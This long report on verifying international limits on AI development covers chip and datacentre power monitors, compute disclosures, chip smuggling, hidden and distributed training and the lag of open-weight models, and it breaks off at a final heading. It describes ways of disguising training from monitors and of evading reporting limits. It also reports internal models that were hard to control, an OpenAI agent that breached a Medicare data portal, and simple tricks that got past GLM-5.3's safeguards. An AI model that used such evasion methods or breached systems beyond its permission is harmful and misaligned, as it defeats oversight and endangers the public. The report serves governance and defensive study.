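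India's smallpox programme could not be sure that searchers who reported no cases had looked properly, so it asked them to report chickenpox as well. Inspectors could test a data center's monitor in a similar way, by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's tests, a working monitor flagged all the ordinary training, and one broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. But another faulty monitor caught ordinary training and missed a disguised run, so inspectors would have to test with disguised training too. They would also have to supervise the original reference recording and spread it over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

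Even a good monitor can't show that training has taken place, because an alarm means only that the chip did something its owner hadn't declared. Harmless calculations unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Training that threw away its results also looked suspicious, although it produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

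### From one chip to a whole site

If each of the 29,000 H100s in the earlier training run example had a monitor that gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,300 false alarms an hour. They could ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off thousands of alarms at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip, and the reference would have to cover the many models a real company serves and the changes in customer demand throughout the day.

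Another option is to measure the whole site's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* why training might be recognizable even from that measurement. Chips that are training one model together calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again, so the site's power rises and falls roughly once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at random.

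The rhythm of a training run can drift, for example when one overheating chip slows all the others, and a test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that follows a frequency as it drifts. With five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, and gave a false alarm 1% of the time. The meter needs only two readings a second, so inspectors could probably fit one to an existing data center.

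They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only an extreme form of one of them worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale experiments, training with this disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. If that held for a large run, a project that needed 29,000 chips would need 56,000 to 106,000 and would be easier to find by tracking chip sales.

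However, all of the power data was simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had to choose how strongly inference would make the power fluctuate. They also assumed that the main training run accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so a run on 29,000 would use only 2% of the total. A single meter for the site might well not detect it, and inspectors would have to measure power in separate parts of the building.

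Even so, suppose the method works as well in practice as in the simulation. In the earlier example of 500 large data centers and five dangerous projects, if the rules forbade all training and the five projects used the best available disguise, inspectors would find four or five of them after a day, with an average of 0.5 false alarms. About 90% of the inspectors' alarms would be correct, compared with 1% if they judged by size alone.

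If the rules allowed 100 of the sites to train ordinary models, the meters would detect that training too, and only about 4% of the alarms would point to a violation. Inspectors could ignore alarms from those 100 sites, but then anyone who wanted to train a dangerous model would do it there. Inspectors can tell from a site's electricity use that it is training a model, but they probably can't tell what the model will be able to do.

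### Company records and outside auditors

Inspectors need information from inside the company to tell permitted research from forbidden research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to start delaying more capable AI as soon as possible.

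Dean and Larsen worked out what such a report would involve. The company would keep a record of everything its chips did, including how long each job took, which chips it used and who started it. For a research job, the record would include the code and data. For a customer's request, it would include the model, the length of the text and usually the conversation itself, unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

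The company would then convert all its chips to a common unit, such as H100s, and sort the work into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI. The most important distinction is between research that makes models more capable and research that doesn't. Dean and Larsen admit this distinction is hard to define. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if its main purpose is safety.

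In the sample report, the company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, including 2% for customer requests that it later uses in training. Another 19% goes to serving other customer requests, 4% to checking for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Under an agreement to slow down, the company would cut capabilities research to 20% and use 51% to serve customers.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Random checks would make it risky to misclassify a large capabilities project. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal penalties. For example, the figures could be included in a company's financial disclosures, which would give executives and board members a personal reason to check them.

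Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using other chips somewhere else. Lifland considers both checks necessary for almost any plan to slow AI development without shutting the chips off. For example, a rule might require a company to wait before using a new model for its own research. An auditor couldn't confirm that the company was obeying if some of its chips were missing from the records.

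Another reason to record research as well as training runs is that a rule delaying only training would let researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. When the delay ended, the company could use them all at once and make a sudden leap, or a rival could steal them before then. Lifland therefore prefers a limit on research computing, though with only medium confidence in the overall argument. Developers would also have trouble passing off a project to build something dangerous as ordinary research if an auditor could read its code.

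The proposal's obvious weakness is that the company writes the records. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. For a company with as much computing power as Colossus 2, 6% would equal 90,000 H100s, enough for three of the 29,000-chip training runs at once.

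Such disclosures therefore seem better for measuring how fast a company is moving than for ruling out a single forbidden project. With an error of 6%, a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20% would still be obvious, but one dangerous training run could go unnoticed.

### Whether to check only inference

Some researchers would make it easier to check how data centers are used by temporarily banning all training. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification and contrasts it with training verification, in which inspectors check that training stays within agreed limits. AI 2040, a plan for managing advanced AI, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding training verification later.

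One way to check inference is to repeat some of it. The company keeps a record of every prompt and answer. The inspectors pick some at random, run the same prompts through the permitted model on equipment they trust, and compare the results. If one answer in a thousand were false and the inspectors checked 5,000, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Cryptography may eventually serve the same purpose without anyone repeating the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that it came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, among other uses.

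Both methods show where the recorded answers came from, but not whether the chips did anything else. A company could answer every customer honestly and train a model with the remaining capacity, so inspectors also need a way to account for the rest of the chips' time.

Banning training also doesn't make inference harmless, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's attempts at problems, which it then learns from. Partly for this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that checking inference would slow training substantially only if the checks were stricter than any known prototype.

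Lui warns against putting most of the field's money and political effort into inference verification, though he doesn't oppose work on it. Training verification is probably harder to build, but it would let some training continue. If inspectors can verify only a complete halt, governments that would accept a limit but not a halt have nothing to sign, which could prevent any agreement. However, a halt that inspectors can check may be worth more than a limit they can't, especially in an emergency. Starting with inference makes sense if work on training continues alongside it.

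### How close the tools are to use

Engineers have built parts of these systems, but not a system that could monitor a large data center. Perrigo (2026), in the August TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers as "a small group". Amodo, one of the companies involved, also provided the chip and the sensor for Kimpson's experiment.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system on a single rack of H200s. Devices on the network cables copy the data going in and out, and the system repeats some of the calculations to check them. Amodo is also working on power measurements and on ways to wipe a chip's memory, so that an operator can't keep hidden work there. An early wiping test apparently took about 24 hours on one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped.

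More people are studying how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss the problem. Inspection would still be difficult, because a large site has thousands of racks and its owner may be a government that has spent years looking for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment.

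David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and use inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again for permitted purposes. The writer is not an expert, but the reasoning is sound. A building that should be switched off is much easier to check, because any significant heat or power use is suspicious. However, a shutdown would also stop everything useful the chips were doing.

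The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most robust solution was to stop making the chips, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He considers technical verification complicated and less reliable, and thinks there may be only a few years in which to act. Stopping production would avoid the need to determine how new chips are being used, but would do nothing about the millions already in use.

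### Whether a model's behavior can serve as the symptom

Smallpox itself caused the rash, whereas a data center is only a place where somebody could train a dangerous model. A finished model's behavior is a closer equivalent to the rash. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer system, that is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, whatever its data center looks like. This sign doesn't weaken as algorithms improve.

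However, a model's behavior can be observed only once the model exists, and by then someone may already have copied the weights. Good behavior can also be misleading, because the model may not have been asked to do anything harmful or may be able to detect that it is being tested. Good behavior is therefore weaker evidence of safety than bad behavior is of danger, much as the absence of a rash didn't prove that someone was free of the smallpox virus.

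Outsiders can observe only the models they can access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

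Keeping a dangerous model from the public is often sensible, but it also prevents governments and independent researchers from seeing signs of the danger. The company can still use the model for research, and the model might still escape its controls or be stolen. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Like a family with a smallpox patient at home, a developer's employees can see what is wrong, but the authorities depend on them to report it.

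Sometimes even an incident outside the company goes unreported for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

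The delay was about three months, whereas smallpox programmes aimed to discover outbreaks within two weeks. The breach was a specific sign that an AI agent had done something it shouldn't, and no satellite or power meter would have detected it. But the government most directly affected didn't know about the breach, so it could not respond.

Company records could shorten such delays. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record which model performed each internal job, so an auditor could see if a company was relying heavily on a model it had never released. The auditor could then ask about that model and arrange for independent researchers to test it.

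## How much computing power could be kept undeclared

Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is. Any agreement to limit AI therefore has to deal with undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that their owners hide from inspectors. Iran and Iraq could hide smallpox epidemics for only a year or two because the disease kept spreading. Hidden chips don't spread, so a government might keep them secret for much longer.

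A hidden project would need a tiny share of the world's supply. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and the world has the equivalent of about 20 million. Because chips differ in speed, researchers count in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

### New chips and old ones

New chips would be the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, because governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate. A factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. Secret production could become possible if dangerous projects came to need only simpler chips, but even then the factory would be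 easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would have to search only for those made before the agreement began. Epoch AI has already traced more than three-quarters of the world's leading chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster would probably be far smaller, since the million chips would belong to many different owners, most with no reason to hide anything.

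### Smuggling into China

The best evidence of how many chips can escape official control comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It would be enough for 22 of the 29,000-chip training runs at once.

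The researchers reached this number in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled or have gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% had come to light, with 25% as the middle value. The result was about 530,000.

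The second method started from the sellers inside China. The researchers assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but each has a roughly tenfold range, so their agreement is weak evidence. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. However, the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

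Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro (Fortune, 2026). They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the chips did.

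The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. But treaty inspectors would also compare chips purchased with chips present, and here that comparison revealed a gap large enough for a major training run.

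Fortune also describes two smaller attempts that law enforcement stopped, according to the Justice Department. They allegedly involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200 chips.

Trade records show only a small part of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Together these are worth less than 1% of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. Such records, like official smallpox figures, are better evidence that a problem exists than of its size.

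US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only ones they already suspected, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

Smuggled chips would not necessarily go undeclared under a treaty. Selling them is legal inside China, and many may be in ordinary data centers that the Chinese government could declare. But Nvidia's sales records would list the wrong location for these chips, so inspectors would have to find them some other way.

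One option is to add up the computing power a country appears to be using and compare the total with its estimated chip supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from its uses, including 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, industrial systems and work related to the military. The writer was least confident in this number because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace". A secret government project would probably leave as little.

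### Undeclared sites on land

Chips are harder to hide once they are running. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, roughly as much power as 110,000 American homes use. The electricity company would notice, but it might be helping the government hide the site. Scher and Thiergart also caution that grid analysis has limits and that satellite images may miss underground construction. A site with its own power plant might not appear in grid data, although it would still have to get rid of its heat.

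Smaller sites are hard to recognize even if nobody disguises them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Including smaller sites also greatly increases the number of places to check. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

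Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. That range includes the 29,000 chips in the example. They note that researchers have studied concealment very little, so their conclusion reflects a lack of evidence as much as any known success at hiding. Intelligence agencies may also find sites that public researchers can't.

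### Undeclared sites under water

A few companies have put data centers on the seabed, where cold water makes cooling easy. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a government could secretly train a model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Existing submarine power cables carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required, so power would not be the main problem.

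The need for repairs would make it hard to run a large undeclared cluster in a sealed site. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, and less than 1% of them failed. But the capsule used only 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug a connection or clean a cable. A rich government could install large amounts of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect severe costs and delays.

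An underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running. The water carries its heat away, and the warming at the surface is roughly

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth).

Releasing 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 0.3 °C, assuming a current of 0.17 meters a second, a site 100 meters wide and mixing in the top ten meters. Natural variation is at least that large, and most open coastal water moves faster, which would reduce the warming further. In a calm lake or inlet, the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4 °C, which would be easier to see. SatVu's new thermal satellite takes sharp images but lacks the infrared bands needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

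Listening works slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source.

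Cameras and radar can't detect a site 35 meters underwater, but they can detect its construction. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay the necessary power cables, and outsiders can track them. The few shipyards able to make the pressure vessels are also well known. These methods would miss a site finished before monitoring began, although repair ships might later reveal it.

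Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding chips underwater is possible but unlikely. It would be easier to maintain them underground, and easier still to put them in an ordinary industrial building. Land-based sites may be easier to find once built, but building them attracts much less attention.

### Training across many sites

A project could also avoid having one large site. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe two ways to do this. In distributed training, a developer spreads the work over several clusters of chips. In decentralised training, a community of volunteers contributes the computing power.

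Large companies already use distributed training. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Such data centers can be large enough to see, so the greater concern is training across clusters too small to attract attention.

Chips training one model normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for a while before the clusters combine what they have learned. This needs much less communication but wastes computing, because the copies drift apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated the loss with a simulator:

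useful compute = total compute × η × χ.

Here η (eta) is the share of the work that remains useful after losses from splitting it up, and χ (chi) is a penalty for having to build a smaller model than ideal, since each cluster has limited memory.

Rahman tested this under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over slow internet connections, η was 0.39 and χ was 0.21. Together, these mean that only about 8% of the total work would count, and the model would be about as good as one trained in a single data center with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The project would need 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 34 clusters and $31 million of hardware, so Rahman concluded that developers could use small clusters to evade existing and proposed rules.

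These are predictions, and public distributed runs have been much smaller. Rahman checked the simulator against the distributed training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Its clusters spent 94.5% of their time computing and very little waiting for one another. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per weight for each piece of text. If the developers used about 20 pieces of text per weight, a common ratio for efficient training, the run took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 took about 800 times as much.

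*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also describes how a developer could hide a project without hiding any chips, by renting from several cloud companies and staying below the reporting limit at each. Counting chips would not reveal this, so the companies would have to compare customer records to detect it.

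The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft treaty, responded to Rahman's findings by adding a limit on memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that the limit would nearly double the cost of evasion and that evaders would need five times as many clusters.

### Searching for small clusters

Even small clusters use a noticeable amount of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Clusters also run day and night, so their power use stays close to its peak, whereas an ordinary business averages about half its peak. Of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six used power that steadily.

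Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each probably using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the readings further along and reduced the theft by more than 80%.

This gets harder if the chips share an electricity meter with a much larger user. Inspectors would then have to visit places that might contain chips. Parshall assumes that a place could hide a cluster only if its average power use was at least five times the cluster's, which leaves about 235,000 possible places in the United States for a cluster of 16. If k of N possible places contain chips and inspectors visit n at random, their chance of finding at least one is approximately

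1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

The table shows how many visits would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years.

| Training run | Hidden clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Large projects are easier to catch because they need more clusters, and finding one cluster could lead inspectors to the others. If efficiency gains later cut the computation needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵, inspectors would have to make nine times as many visits.

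Using fewer, larger clusters would not help the project much. One site with 2,048 chips could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in two years on only 3.3 megawatts. But fewer than 1,000 places in the United States could hide it under Parshall's assumptions, and 329 inspections a year would give the same 95% chance of finding it.

Several of these assumptions favor the inspectors. If they recognized only half the clusters they visited, they would need twice as many visits. If small clusters could be hidden in much larger places than the basic calculation allows, inspectors would need 6,748 visits a year for the 10²⁶ FLOP run and almost 40,000 for the 10²⁵ FLOP run. Parshall also leaves out sites with their own power supply.

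The number of clusters needed is also uncertain. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed internet connections ten times as fast. The 10²⁶ FLOP run needed 298 clusters instead of Rahman's 4,706, even with the treaty's memory limit.

Most importantly, the method assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data and enter the buildings. That is plausible when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory, but a government looking for another government's secret project might be able to do neither.

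### What people may reveal

People can reveal a project that meters and satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, each of which might eventually be enough on its own:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
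- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images would be an extra source of evidence, along with inspections and suppliers' records. The first three layers need years of engineering, while the last three could start much sooner and could also expose chips at undeclared locations. The weakness of the last three is that they depend on how many people know about a project, how loyal those people are and how well they can lie.

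A dispersed project is likely to involve more people who could report it. MIRI imagines technicians visiting tens of thousands of clusters, and considers it impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians would report the project. The argument is weaker for a smaller project. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians might look after 130 clusters if the clusters were close together. Electricians, internet providers and staff at each building might also notice something unusual.

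Suppose that one person at each of 130 places knows about the chips and has a 1% chance of reporting them each year. The chance that at least one does so within two years is

1 − 0.99²⁶⁰ ≈ 93%.

If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one of them does falls to 23%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the people involved wouldn't act independently. A government could choose loyal staff, tell them little and threaten their families. Bangladesh's vaccinators concealed smallpox cases when officials punished them for reporting, and the penalties for exposing a secret military project would be much worse.

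MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers calls whistleblower protections an easy first step because they need no new technology. These protections would work best for people who could leave the country or contact inspectors safely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at companies and data centers and be able to question them about their work. This might expose a link to a hidden site, for example if an experienced engineer had disappeared from a declared project.

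Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared computing power without the other government's permission. CNAS (2025) suggested making export-control enforcement a top priority for US intelligence, with a joint team to analyze smuggling. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI spreads false reports widely and makes electronic communications less secure. But it also predicts that counterintelligence services will use AI to anticipate where spies will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

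More intrusive checks could make governments less willing to sign an agreement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each additional check may expose valuable secrets, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt about whether the other side is cheating. For example, inspectors who could search any factory for a few racks of chips would also learn a lot about the factory.

### Estimates of the chance of detection

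Published figures on detection describe different things, so they can't be combined into one probability of catching a secret project. Epoch AI assumes that 25% of smuggling under today's export controls has become public. Parshall sets a 95% target for detection and calculates how many inspections are needed to reach it. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that one government would find another's hidden site.

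The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The estimate assumes that most chips are in data centers too large to hide and that inspectors can trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would also control where new chips went.

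Hiding 1.5% of today's chips worldwide would conceal about 300,000 H100-equivalents. China has perhaps 2 million, including smuggled ones, so 1.5% of its stock would be about 30,000, just enough to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. Plan A would begin in the late 2020s, when both countries will have many more chips, so 1.5% would be a larger number.

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about right. With a third of the country's computing power smuggled in, inspectors would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5% overall, even if they found every other chip. Sales records would be little help in finding smuggled chips. The Chinese government could declare them voluntarily, but the 98.5% figure is supposed to hold even if the government tries to cheat.

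How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what a government hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from research on inspections, in which a rational government cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If a government values a successful secret project as much as it fears the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it values success 19 times as much, inspectors need a 95% chance of detecting the project. In Parshall's calculation, raising that chance to 99% would take only about 1.4 times as many inspections, but it would deter a government that valued success up to 99 times as much as it feared the penalty.

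## Whether small undetected projects could be dangerous while the largest are watched

Inspectors will probably miss some hidden projects, so it matters how much harm those projects could do. Smallpox teams missed nearly all silent infections, but this hardly mattered because people without a rash seem to have infected almost nobody. Some researchers expect small AI projects to be less dangerous too, because they will reach dangerous capabilities later than the largest ones, after governments have had time to prepare. Others reply that a model capable of catastrophe is just as dangerous when it runs in a small facility.

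### Why the largest projects reach new capabilities first

Efficiency gains help everyone who trains AI models, including the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. A method that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the richest company train a better model than any before it.

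They count cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Their model of this is

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training, fₕ converts money into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve every year. If some dangerous capability needs a certain level of performance, the largest spender reaches it first, a medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest spender is far ahead.

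The formula for capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of the delay. If two developers use equally good methods, the smaller one reaches the larger one's present level after

ln(larger training compute ÷ smaller training compute) ÷ ln(g) years,

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. A hidden project with 800 H100s could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. xAI used about 180 times as much to train Grok 4. The hidden project would match Grok 4 in about three years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and in nearly five years if it improved threefold. In reality the methods wouldn't be equally good, because leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Those companies also keep spending more, which doesn't delay the hidden project but does mean that it is further behind when it arrives.

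Pilz and colleagues mention two exceptions that weaken this argument. Some dangerous models may be narrow and need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three days, and similar tools could help someone design a weapon. Developers may also fail to notice what their models can do until many people have used them, so watching the largest projects gives a warning only if somebody tests the models thoroughly.

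### How long the warning lasts

The delay is much shorter than three years if a hidden project starts from a downloaded open-weight model instead of training its own. The gap between the best open-weight and the best closed model is therefore a better measure of how much warning governments get.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. For other leading open-weight models, the gap at release ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) to 175 days (Amazon's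 Ergo, the best American one, in December 2026).

Other tests show somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

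Cybersecurity matters more here than general ability because AI can already do serious damage in that field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

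| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These numbers are approximate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

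Leading companies also finish models before they release them, so the true gap is longer than any of these figures. But the extra time gives outsiders little more warning, because they usually can't prepare for a capability until a company tells them about it.

Defenders have already used one such warning. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also good at building complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

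Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI, which has less of a stake in the result, rates GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 compared with 165. Even so, within half a year a free model almost matched a capability that Mythos Preview's developer had considered too dangerous for general release.

### Why a small project could still be as dangerous

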